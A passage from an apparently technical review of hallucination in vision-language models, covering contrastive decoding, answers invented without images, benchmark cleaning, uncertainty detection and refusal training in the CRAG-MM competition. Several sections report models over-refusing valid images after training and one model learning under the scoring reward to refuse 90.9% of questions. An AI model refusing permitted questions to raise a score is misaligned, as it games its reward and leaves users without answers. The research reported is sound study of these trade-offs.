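The most direct control replaced the correction with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and kept the plausibility rule. If the correction contains information about the photograph, random numbers should do worse. For LLaVA-1.5, the only model in this test, 57.2% of captions contained a hallucination with the visual method and 51.4% with random numbers matched to it. For the self-introspective method, the figures were 51.8% with the method and 51.5% with random numbers. Random numbers can't improve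 a caption, and with 500 captions a difference of two or three points could be chance. But the test rules out the claim that these gains need the specific correction.

The researchers also picked out the object names among the ten most likely tokens at each step. In seven of nine combinations of model and method, the correction mostly raised the scores of both real and hallucinated objects or mostly lowered both. They conclude that the correction doesn't distinguish between the two groups, which is too strong for self-introspective decoding. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so raising both groups still helps if the real objects rise more. With self-introspective decoding, the real objects rose more in all three models, by an average of 0.3 to 0.7 points. With the visual method, there was almost no difference.

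Bendre and colleagues conclude that a new decoding method should have to beat both greedy decoding and a structureless control, such as random noise or a constant. This standard seems reasonable, and neither test takes much to run.

### What defenders can point to

The negative results cover a narrow range of models. Yin and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes and Qwen-VL. Bendre and colleagues examined the internals of LLaVA-1.5-7B only, and added Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B for the caption tests. All are open models with at most 13 billion parameters, and none is recent.

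Work on the method has continued despite the critiques. *CHASD* (2026) calls contrastive decoding a dominant approach, and the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) still describes it as effective against object hallucination. Some of the later evidence still relies on a weak baseline, such as the direct sampling used in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Internal Fact-based Contrastive Decoding* (2025). *Contrast Where It Matters* (2026) reports fewer hallucinated objects than "regular" decoding, including on five recent models. Recall also improved on most of the older models, so the captions there didn't simply mention fewer objects. But Leng and colleagues used "regular" to mean random sampling, and if it means the same here, the gain over greedy decoding could be much smaller.

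A more interesting defence is that noise is the wrong way to degrade the input. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that models react differently to noise, lower resolution, edited images and missing images. *CRoPS* (2026) argues that hallucinations have several sources and subtracts the scores produced by several degraded inputs at once. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* reports a method that beats greedy decoding for LLaVA-1.5, both on adversarial POPE questions and in captions, which passes the first of Bendre and colleagues' two tests.

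The best evidence for the original visual method comes from questions with many possible answers, where a push towards "yes" can't help. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to name the dish in 2,424 photographs covering 101 kinds of food, using greedy decoding throughout. The contrast raised accuracy for seven of the nine, including from 53.9% to 57.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and by 1.6 points on average. The gain could still come from shifted thresholds, because subtracting the noisy scores may only cancel a bias towards certain dishes. Their baselines included no random or constant correction, so the results can't rule this out.

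On 512 questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs, the contrast lowered the answer scores of all nine models, by 3.5 points on average. Many of these photographs don't contain the answer, and the method almost never abstains. On the food questions, it abstained in three of 21,816 responses.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to both the plausibility rule and the subtraction. Without an instruction that allows "unknown", the plausibility rule removes that answer before the subtraction. With the instruction, "unknown" often passes the rule, but the model favours it even more when the image is noisy, so the subtraction penalises it. In one example, the dish was beef carpaccio, which LLaVA-Mistral had failed to name in ten tries. With the instruction, abstaining scored 1.44 higher than "Toast" on the clear photograph and 3.06 higher on the noisy one. The method doubles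 the first lead and subtracts the second, which gives 2 × 1.44 − 3.06, or about −0.2, so the model answered "Toast".

Their fix computes the contrast without the instruction and adds it to the scores from the clear photograph with the instruction. For the carpaccio, "unknown" still leads by 0.42, down from 1.44, so the model abstains. They compared this method with greedy decoding under the same instruction, counting both correct answers to the food questions and refusals on dishes the model couldn't name. The repaired contrast did better on six of the nine models.

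## When the model answers without the image

Visual contrastive decoding uses a noisy image to estimate what a model would answer without the picture. A more direct method is to leave the picture out. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no image attached. They tested versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

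On average, more than 60% of replies gave a confident answer without mentioning that the image was missing. The researchers call these answers mirages. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The rate also depended on the prompt. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models gave mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Chat apps pointed out the missing image more often than developer interfaces did, but adding a line saying there was one attachment removed the difference. A failed upload could also leave the model with a prompt that mentions an attachment it never received. With such a line in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each, and its answers were heavily skewed towards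 disease, including heart attacks and melanoma.

Some newer models do better. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), GPT-6 Astra explicitly acknowledged a missing image on 48.0% of 1,116 items, compared with 15.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model with a low figure didn't necessarily describe an imaginary picture on all the remaining items, since it may have guessed the answer.

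Whether a model declines to answer can also depend on the kind of question. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B on questions without their images, and the model declined 293 of 300 about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 about counting. Three other open models never declined.

### Benchmark scores without images

An answer given without the image can still be right. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images and computed

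mirage-score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Each model's average mirage-score, its accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them, was between 70% and 80%. Benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end. These scores include lucky guesses, so on yes/no questions, a model that scores 75% with images would have a mirage-score of 67% if it guessed at random without them and got half right.

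Gemini 3 Pro's image-free accuracy also rose on two medical benchmarks, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA, when the prompt named the dataset the questions came from. The researchers think models learn the patterns of public datasets in training, and perhaps some leaked test questions. Their standard prompts named the dataset for all six benchmarks, so image-free accuracy on ordinary users' questions may well be lower.

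Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks with this instruction than when it wasn't told the image was missing. Asking for guesses therefore misses some of the questions that a model can answer without the image.

The most extreme result came from Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from the ReXVQA benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading multimodal models and scored more than 10% above the radiologists. The questions therefore contain strong clues to the answers, but the other models may not have used them, because they hadn't had the same training.

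### Cleaning the benchmarks

A procedure called B-Clean is designed to make the comparison fairer. Each model first answers the whole benchmark without images. B-Clean then removes every question that at least one model got right, and all the models answer the remaining questions with images. An optional step trains a text-only model to find more questions with predictable answers.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | With images, after cleaning |
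|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
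| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

Asadi and colleagues write that, on every benchmark, each model's accuracy without images was larger than its gain from adding them. Their own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for example, it scored 32.1% without images and gained another 36.7 points with them.

Cleaning removed about three quarters of each benchmark, but lucky guesses explain much of that. If three models guess independently on questions with five options, at least one will be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). B-Clean would therefore remove about half of such a benchmark even if every question needed the image.

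The cleaned scores are also hard to interpret on their own. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is below the 20% that random guessing would give, because the remaining questions are ones it got wrong without the image, and it is wrong again whenever it repeats the same answer with the image. The researchers say the scores are only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. Even in that comparison, the two ranking changes they report depend on differences of about five and ten questions.

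### Why removing the image works when small changes don't

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a fire engine and asks what colour it is. The question alone makes "red" very likely.

1. If the model takes its answer from the question alone, then p(answer | image, question) = p(answer | question), whatever the image shows.
2. Cropping, tilting or blurring changes only the image, so these probabilities stay the same.
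3. The answers to the altered images therefore agree as often as repeated answers to the original do. If the question strongly favours "red", they nearly always agree, and the check passes a stable answer that may be wrong.
4. Removing the image should make "red" less likely if the answer depended on the photograph. If it came from the question alone, its probability won't change.

Repeated sampling can still catch some mirages. An invented licence plate will probably differ from run to run, because nothing in the question favours a particular number. Mirages are harder to catch when the question makes one answer much more likely than the others.

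The converse of the fourth step doesn't hold, because an unchanged answer may be right. Most fire engines are red, so a model that looked carefully at the photograph would give the same answer as one that didn't. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 got 76.0% of the questions right with images and 47.9% right without them, so it got at least 23.9% right both times. A system that withheld every unchanged answer would therefore reject at least 31% of the answers the model got right with images.

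Predictable questions are common elsewhere too. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) used questions from ten fields and found that at least one of five commercial models answered 46.1% of them correctly without the image.

Swapping the image can separate the two cases. If the new photograph shows a yellow fire engine, a model that reads the image should change its answer. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) uses pairs of images with opposite right answers to the same question. A model that ignores the image gets exactly one answer in each pair right, so it scores 50%. Developers can use this test before deployment, when they know the right answers, but a live system usually doesn't have a second image with a known, different answer.

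The way the image is removed also affects the result. In *Beyond Correct Answers*, GPT-4o scored 65.6 points higher with the real image than with none, but only 15.6 points higher than with a plain grey one. Without an image, most of its replies weren't in the required A-or-B format and counted as wrong. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) compared several ways of removing the image for its own method. Blocking the model's attention to the image gave a score of 86.9 on adversarial POPE, compared with 84.7 for a black image. Because a black image is still an image, and an unusual one, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) uses several conditions, including a grey image, a scrambled one, no image and a similar-looking image with a different right answer.

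### Measuring how much the image helped

A check can measure how much the model's certainty depends on the image, which gives more information than whether the answer changed. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, do this with an image-information score. (This is a different Park from the one behind RA-RRG.) H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the tokens of the answer:

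image-information score = H(answer | no image, question) − H(answer | image, question)

A large score means that the image made the model much more certain. Removing the whole image also removes irrelevant background, so VAUQ hides only the parts that matter most. It adds up the attention from the answer's tokens to each patch of the image in the middle and later layers, then masks the patches with the most attention. In one example, it masked 60% of them. The core score is

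core score = H(answer | masked image, question) − H(answer | image, question)

and the final suspicion score is

VAUQ = H(answer | image, question) − α × core score

where α sets the weight of the image. With α = 1, three answers might score as follows:

| Answer | Entropy with the image | Entropy with the mask | Core score | VAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and based on the image | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
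| Confident from the question alone | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Uncertain with or without the mask | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Entropy alone can't distinguish the first two cases. UniVRSE gives its safest score to an answer that is unanimous on both the clear and the noisy image, but VAUQ ranks such an answer as riskier than one that depended on the image.

Park and colleagues tested four small open models. These are the average AUROCs:

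| Test set | Semantic entropy | VL-Uncertainty | VAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLP | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| MM-Vet | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| VisualCoT | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| CV-Bench | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

VAUQ was also much faster. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, it took 0.73 seconds per question, compared with 7.05 for semantic entropy and 13.6 for VL-Uncertainty, because the model doesn't have to generate extra answers. However, VAUQ requires the model's attention weights and token probabilities. The best values of α and the masked share varied between test sets, although using settings chosen on MM-Vet lowered AUROC on CV-Bench by less than a point.

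ViLP also provides a test of the converse problem. It pairs ordinary pictures, which fit common knowledge, with counterfactual ones that contradict it. The AUROCs for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

| Score | Ordinary pictures | Counterfactual pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 0.832 | 0.484 |
| Core score alone | 0.609 | 0.752 |
| Both combined | 0.836 | 0.704 |

Combining the core score with entropy makes sense because a user usually doesn't know in advance whether a picture is ordinary or counterfactual. The core score is a weak guide on ordinary pictures because the right answer is often predictable without the image. Entropy is useless on counterfactual pictures because the model can be confident in the expected answer even though it is wrong.

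Medical reports have the same problem at the level of single phrases. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, split a report into phrases, find the part of the scan that each phrase refers to and blur it. After the model writes the report again, their system, CLEAR, checks whether the phrase is still there and how much its match with the image has changed. A phrase that persists is suspicious, but true statements such as "no focal consolidation" can persist too, because a healthy area still shows no disease after blurring. Stock phrases and findings that are spread across the whole image cause similar problems.

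CLEAR combines several signals for this reason. Averaged over four models, its AUROC on MIMIC-CXR reports was 0.756, compared with 0.697 for VASE (the earlier version of UniVRSE) and 0.675 for semantic entropy. On the short answers of VQA-RAD, CLEAR and VASE scored almost the same, at 0.749 and 0.748.

### Looking for signs inside the model

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to recognise image-free answers from the model's internal state. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained on the numbers inside a network. Training the probes first required examples of answers in which the model ignored an image it had been given.

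They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and non-mirage-like if, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer. They left out the cases in between. To keep the probe from relying on the topic, they also reworded each question four times and looked for pairs of versions with different labels.

One probe used only the internal state h from the run with the image. Another used the difference between two runs:

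Δh = h(with image) − h(without image)

On balanced tests, where guessing gives 50%, the probes trained on these pairs had the following accuracy:

| Model and questions | With-image run only | Difference between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, all three benchmarks | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, all three benchmarks | 61.2% | 77.4% |

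The high figures for the difference probe are less impressive than they look because its labels come from comparing the answers with and without the image, and the probe may largely reproduce that comparison. It also needs the second run, after which a developer can compare the two answers directly. The single-run probe would be more useful because it needs no second run, but it is much less accurate. Neither probe predicts whether the answer is wrong.

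Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that image-free answers have two causes. In some cases the model answers from clues in the text, and in others it forms something like a false image internally. To separate them, they measured how much the question's wording helped with the right answer:

PHI = log p(right answer | question) − log p(right answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the wording made the right answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD, the average was −0.41, so the wording made it less likely, yet most answers still counted as mirage-like. The researchers present the false-image explanation as a hypothesis and haven't tested it by changing the internal states. If it is correct, cleaning a benchmark's text won't remove all mirages.

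### What models say about a missing input

A simpler check would be to ask the model whether it has enough information. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested this in September 2026 on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They gave each model part of the input, such as a film's plot summary without its poster. The model named the film's genres, predicted what it would answer if it also had the poster, and said whether the summary was sufficient. The researchers then gave it both the summary and the poster and compared the answers.

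| Task | Predicted changes | Actual changes |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres from a summary and a poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Network-flow problems as text and as an image | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions with two sets of camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |
| Even or odd functions as text and as an image | 0.0% | 7.4% |

These figures are medians over the models and over which part was missing. Answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of 80 combinations, and no answers changed in the other two. The film figure is high partly because any difference in the list of genres counted as a change, but a looser rule lowered it only to 62.9%.

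When a model did output a warning that its input was insufficient, the warning was often correct. For films, the answer changed in 77.6% of the cases with a warning, only slightly more than the 70.1% expected from random warnings, and the warnings covered just 13.9% of the answers that changed. Warnings were more useful for driving questions, with a median precision of 100% and coverage of 58.6%. A model's statement that it has enough information is therefore a poor substitute for supplying or removing the input and comparing the answers.

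### Training models to decline

A different approach is to train the model to decline when the image is missing or wrong. Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training does little to discourage image-free answers. The best model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best one that uses it, but only by

H(answer | question) − H(answer | image, question)

If the question alone predicts a yes/no answer with 90% certainty, this difference is at most 0.33, compared with 0.69 when both answers are equally likely. Ordinary training data also contains no blank or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to respond to them.

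Their method, TIDE, has two stages. The first adjusts the connection between the image encoder and the language model so that a question matches its own image better than other images. The second pairs each question with four images in turn: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one from another field. The model learns to answer when it has the right image and to decline otherwise. The researchers used 3,000 questions, which made 12,000 training examples.

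They ran this in October 2026 on ten base models, some with several random seeds, for 15 runs in total. Before training, the models gave mirages on 45.0% to 88.2% of invalid images. Afterwards, the range was 2.9% to 18.1%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs, the rates were:

| Invalid image | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
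| Wrong, but of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |

The remaining errors are mostly on images swapped for others of the same type, such as another patient's chest X-ray. A blank image is easy to recognise without reading the question, but another patient's X-ray looks like the sort of image the question is about.

The second stage is mainly responsible for lowering the mirage rate. The first stage alone raised Qwen's rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. In a separate comparison, training only on valid images raised it from 44.7% to 96.4%, and training on unanswerable questions about valid images left it at 77.3%. Training on all four kinds of image lowered it to 6.1%. Evidently, training must include invalid images for the model to learn to decline them.

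However, it also declines some valid images. Qwen's rate of declining valid images rose from 2.6% to 14.8% on average, and individual runs ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. One InternVL3-8B run had the lowest mirage rate of all, 2.9%, but declined 44.3% of valid images.

Whether training is worthwhile depends on how often images are invalid. Suppose 10 of 1,000 uploads are invalid, with the same mix of types as in the test. Training would cut Qwen's mirages from about 4.5 to 1, but the model would decline about 120 more valid images. A hospital might accept that if staff can check the refusals, but most developers of consumer apps probably wouldn't. Developers can reduce the refusals after training by making the first token of a refusal less likely. In one run, this cut refusals from 29.2% to 10.0%, with a mirage rate of 10.3%.

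A developer who can't train the model can put a gate in front of it. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, compare the question with patches of the image inside CLIP, a separate image-text encoder. Their gate adds up four measures:

score = 0.50 × final similarity + 0.25 × late-layer match + 0.15 × gain from early to late layers + 0.10 × slope across layers

Three quarters of the 19,004 examples were invalid, so a system that always answered would have a mirage rate of 75%. The 14 models tested had rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. The gate reduced the rate to 7.5%, which means it let through 10% of the invalid examples. Its overall accuracy was 83.5%, so it may have rejected as many as 36% of the valid ones.

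Ahmed and colleagues compared their training with a similar gate based on SigLIP, another image-text encoder. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both methods gave a mirage rate of 6.0%, but the trained model answered 45.4% of valid questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for the gated model. In 13 other comparisons at matched refusal rates, the trained model had clearly fewer mirages in nine and the gated model in one. Simply telling Qwen to abstain when necessary gave a mirage rate of 7.0%, but it declined to answer for 38.0% of valid images.

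These mirage rates are probably too high in absolute terms, because human reviewers confirmed only about 60% of the mirages that the automatic judge flagged. But the reviewers ranked the models and methods they checked in the same order as the judge. The improvement also carried over to MMStar, a separate benchmark, where the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% and accuracy stayed at about 57%.

But Ahmed and colleagues found that training the model to decline when given the wrong image did not clearly improve its accuracy on the illusions and misleading questions of HallusionBench. Accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after.

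## Both checks together in questions from smart glasses: CRAG-MM and the 2025 KDD Cup

Someone wearing smart glasses can look at a parked car and ask whether that model is still in production. To answer, a system has to work out which car the wearer means, identify the model and look up its production status, which isn't in the picture. Any of these steps can fail, so developers often combine outside evidence with a check on the finished answer.

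In *CRAG-MM* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues at Meta turned this task into a benchmark. It has 6,462 single questions and 1,956 conversations about 7,943 images. About 79% of the images show a first-person view, and some of these are deliberately dark, blurred, tilted or cut off. Most of the questions require facts that aren't in the image.

The benchmark comes with two search tools. The image search covers 68,000 pictures of 26,000 known things, with a set of facts for each, and the web search covers 800,000 pages. Both include plenty of irrelevant material, such as pictures of similar-looking objects.

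The 2025 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining competition, used CRAG-MM for three tasks. Task 1 allowed only the image search, Task 2 added the web search, and Task 3 consisted of conversations. AIcrowd's *Meta CRAG Challenge 2025 Winners Announcement* reports more than 900 participants and 5,000 entries. Teams had to use Meta's Llama models on limited hardware and answer within ten seconds.

### A penalty for wrong answers

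A right answer scores +1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1. The average is called truthfulness:

truthfulness = share right − share wrong

If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

The expected score from answering is above zero only if p, the probability of being right, is above 50%, so a system should abstain whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. More generally, if a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses c points, the system should answer only when p is above c/(1 + c). For a hospital that considers a wrong answer nine times as bad as a right one is good, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% confident.

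A system that always abstains scores zero, and some entries scored below that. The pipeline in *EURECOM participation @CRAG-MM 2025 challenge* (2025) used both search tools and scored −0.176 in Task 2 and −0.081 in Task 3. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) applies the same scoring to text-only questions.

Under this rule, a check raises the score if more than half of the answers it withholds are wrong. This is easy to achieve when the model is usually wrong, because even withholding answers at random brings a negative score closer to zero. A score above zero is better evidence that the system can tell which of its answers are right.

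GPT-4o graded the benchmark's answers. Its grades matched human grades about 99% of the time, but only 68% of the answers it marked wrong were wrong. The 68% figure would be higher for a system that makes more mistakes. In the competition, people regraded the top teams' answers to decide the final ranking.

### Finding the right object

The image search index contains 93.4% of the things people ask about, but searching with the whole photograph finds the right one only 51.9% of the time. Cropping the photograph by hand raises this to 58.0%, so background clutter explains only a small part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from lookalikes, such as two similar models of car.

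Web search does better. Its top 50 results contain the necessary facts for an estimated 88.6% of questions. But a useful text query has to name the object, so the system still needs to identify it.

*CRAG-MM-Diagnostics* (Oh, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2026) examines at which stage systems fail, using 1,149 of the questions labeled with the name and position of the object in each image. GPT-5 failed to name the object in about 40% of cases, but supplying the right name would fix only 20.9% of its wrong answers. Most of the other errors came from missing knowledge or faulty reasoning.

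Some questions are also ambiguous. For example, "this car" could refer to several cars in the photograph. Changing it to "the grey car on the right" improved the models' ability to locate the object by 44% on average. Real glasses might be able to use the direction of the wearer's gaze to identify the object, but the benchmark doesn't record gaze.

Oh and colleagues also built a system that crops the object before searching for similar images. It raised GPT-5's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and a Qwen model's by 8.5. The system also retrieves text, so cropping may not account for the whole gain.

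### CRUISE, stage by stage

Team CRUISE, from the University of New South Wales, came third in Task 1 with a system that combines retrieved evidence and a consistency check. Chen, Wongso and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG*. Suppose the wearer looks at a red kettle and asks how much it holds:

1. **Routing:** a small text model decides whether the question needs outside information and whether the answer changes over time, as a price does. If the image is enough, the system skips retrieval.
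2. **Retrieval:** Llama 3.2 11B, a vision-language model, describes the image in one sentence with the question in mind. The system retrieves ten items, splits them into paragraphs and ranks these against the question and description. It keeps up to three paragraphs.
3. **Two answers:** the same Llama model writes one answer with the paragraphs and one without.
4. **Consistency judgement:** the model gets both answers, the image and the paragraphs, and outputs "yes" or "no" depending on whether the answers are consistent.
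5. **Chain-of-verification:** the model checks the answer that used the evidence and gives it a confidence score from 0 to 1.
6. **Final rule:** the system decides whether to answer.

| Situation | Output |
|---|---|
| Time-sensitive question, poor search results | "I don't know" |
| Evidence found, answers agree, confidence at least 0.9 | The answer written with the evidence |
| No evidence, answers agree, confidence 1.0 | The answer |
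| Anything else | "I don't know" |

The retrieval stage has a cut-off that adapts to the ten best paragraph scores:

cut-off = max(0.1, median − 1.5 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how far the scores typically lie from their median. The adaptive part of the threshold can't be higher than the median, so at least half of the paragraphs pass it. Since the system keeps at most three paragraphs, the adaptive part has no effect when there are five or more to choose from. In practice, the system keeps the three highest-scoring paragraphs, leaving out any that score below 0.1.

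The consistency judgement has a bigger drawback. Suppose the model's own guess for the kettle is 1.7 litres, while the retrieved page correctly gives 1.5. The system abstains because the answers disagree. This protects against copying a fact about the wrong kettle, but it also discards answers that the evidence has corrected. If the judgement works as intended, the system can answer only questions that the model could already answer without retrieval, so retrieval can only confirm those answers.

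Chain-of-verification normally drafts, questions and revises an answer in separate steps, but CRUISE puts the check into a single prompt. The model should assess the answer as a whole, then split the question into smaller ones and check each part. But it has to write its confidence score first, so that the system still gets a score if time runs out. The score therefore can't depend on the smaller questions, which the model hasn't written yet, and the step works more like a single self-rating.

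The prompt also requires a score of zero if the answer needs a name, date or number that appears in neither the evidence nor the image. This is a sensible safeguard against guessing if the model can identify these cases.

The same Llama model writes the image description and both answers, then judges and scores them, so one misreading of the image can affect every stage. The team wanted to train a separate verifier, but software and hardware limits prevented this.

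### An ablation with 104 questions

Chen and colleagues tested versions of the system with parts removed. They report percentages, all of which fit a sample of 104 questions:

| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 26 | 62 | 16 | −34.6% |
| Llama with plain retrieval | 29 | 65 | 10 | −34.6% |
| CRUISE without either check | 4 | 1 | 99 | 2.9% |
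| CRUISE with the consistency judgement only | 5 | 0 | 99 | 4.8% |
| Full CRUISE system | 15 | 3 | 86 | 11.5% |

Plain retrieval gave three more right answers and three more wrong ones, so the hallucination rate rose from 59.6% to 62.5%. The full system reduced the rate to 2.9% but answered only 17% of the questions. It gave 62 fewer wrong answers than plain retrieval and 14 fewer right ones.

These results don't show how much the consistency judgement helps. The version without either check already abstained on 95% of the questions, leaving only five answers to check. Adding the judgement left the number of abstentions at 99 but replaced one wrong answer with a right one. A check that only withholds answers can't correct them, so the difference probably comes from randomness in the answers or the grading.

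Chain-of-verification appears to have raised the number of answers from 5 to 18, and the team credits it with making the system less cautious. But the published rule requires both consistency and a high confidence score before the system answers, so removing one requirement should allow more answers, not fewer. The reduced versions must therefore have used a different rule or differed in some other way. A more useful test would start from plain retrieval, which answered 94 of the 104 questions, and add one check at a time.

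The sample is also very small. The full system got 15 of its 18 answers right, or 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 96%. The top entry on the automatic leaderboard for Task 1 scored 7.3%, so CRUISE must have scored lower there than the 11.5% it got locally. According to ADM+S Centre's *Award winning tech enhances information retrieval in wearable AI devices*, the system was in the top ten on the preliminary leaderboard and rose to third when people graded the answers.

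### Training the model to refuse

Other teams changed the model itself. Team db3, from Peking University and Huawei, came second in Tasks 1 and 2 and first in Task 3, and won the grand prize for first-person images. In *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025), Xia, Chen and colleagues describe three kinds of refusal training:

- **Examples:** if the current system gets a question wrong, the target answer becomes "I don't know". Otherwise, the target is the right answer.
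- **Preferences:** the model learns to prefer a right answer to a refusal, and a refusal to a wrong answer.
- **Rewards:** the model tries answers and receives points according to the competition's scoring.

Whether a question counts as answerable therefore depends on the system. A question about a rare plant may be unanswerable for a small model but easy for a larger one, so the training data would need new labels if the model or search tool changed.

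The team also used a consistency check. Several trained versions of the model answered each question, and the system grouped equivalent answers and chose the answer with the most support. Choosing the best combination of versions produced large gains on local data, but the gains didn't carry over to the competition, so the team simplified its final entry.

For retrieval, db3 rewrote questions to include the object's name. "When does this car stop production?" might become a question about the Volkswagen Beetle. The system could potentially answer about 33% of questions with their original wording and 44% when a trained Llama model rewrote them. Rewriting with GPT-4o raised this to 46%, or 60% if GPT-4o also received the right answer, which usually revealed the object's name.

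A team from the Chinese company Meituan won Task 1, which was meant to test image retrieval. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *A Curriculum Learning Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, report that they left out image search because it was so noisy. Their winning system answered from the photograph and the question alone.

The team first tried using the competition's scoring as the reward from the start. The model learned to refuse 90.9% of questions and answered only 5.9% correctly. This makes sense, because before this stage its wrong answers outnumbered its right ones by about two to one, so refusing quickly raised its score. Refusing so often also left it with few chances to learn better answers.

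The solution was to start with about 1,300 questions that GPT-4.1 could answer, then mix in harder ones. With web search, the results on the team's own test questions were:

| Training stage | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions only | 34.9% | 59.5% | 5.6% |
| Equal numbers of easy and hard | 33.8% | 30.2% | 36.0% |
| About two hard questions for each easy one | 28.2% | 13.1% | 58.7% |

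The second stage removed 29.3 points of wrong answers and only 1.1 points of right ones. The third removed another 17.1 points of wrong answers and 5.6 points of right ones. Both stages were worthwhile under the competition's scoring, though the refusals added by the third stage were more likely to discard a right answer than those added by the second.

### Detectors on internal states

Team y3h2, from the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, came fifth without using retrieval or changing the model's weights. The team's paper, *Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations* (Nakamizo, Miyazato and colleagues, 2025), describes small classifiers that used Llama's internal numbers to estimate whether an answer was right.

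The system averages the numbers at a given point in the network over all the words of the answer, giving a list e. A classifier then computes

estimated probability that the answer is right = σ(w · e + b)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and w and b come from training on answers that a language model had graded. The team combined 65 classifiers, 7 using the output of whole layers and 58 using individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that collect information from other words and the image. If their average is 0.65 or lower, the system outputs "I don't know".

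On single questions, this cut wrong answers from 73.5% to 4.5% and right ones from 20.7% to 8.2%. About 65% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 22% before filtering, so the detectors did much better than withholding answers at random would have. The 58 attention-head classifiers alone did almost as well, with 8.1% right and 4.6% wrong.

The team chose the classifiers and the cut-off using the same questions it used to measure these results. But on the private test set for Task 1, the system got 8.8% right and 5.2% wrong, for the same score of 3.6%. Simpler checks didn't get above zero. Withholding answers with a low word probability scored −2.0% at best, and asking the model whether the image was enough to answer the question scored −3.9%.

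### Comparison with larger models

The teams had to use a small model, so Wang and colleagues also tested larger ones. These are the results for single questions:

| System | Questions | Right | Wrong | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUISE | 104, local test | 14.4% | 2.9% | 83% |
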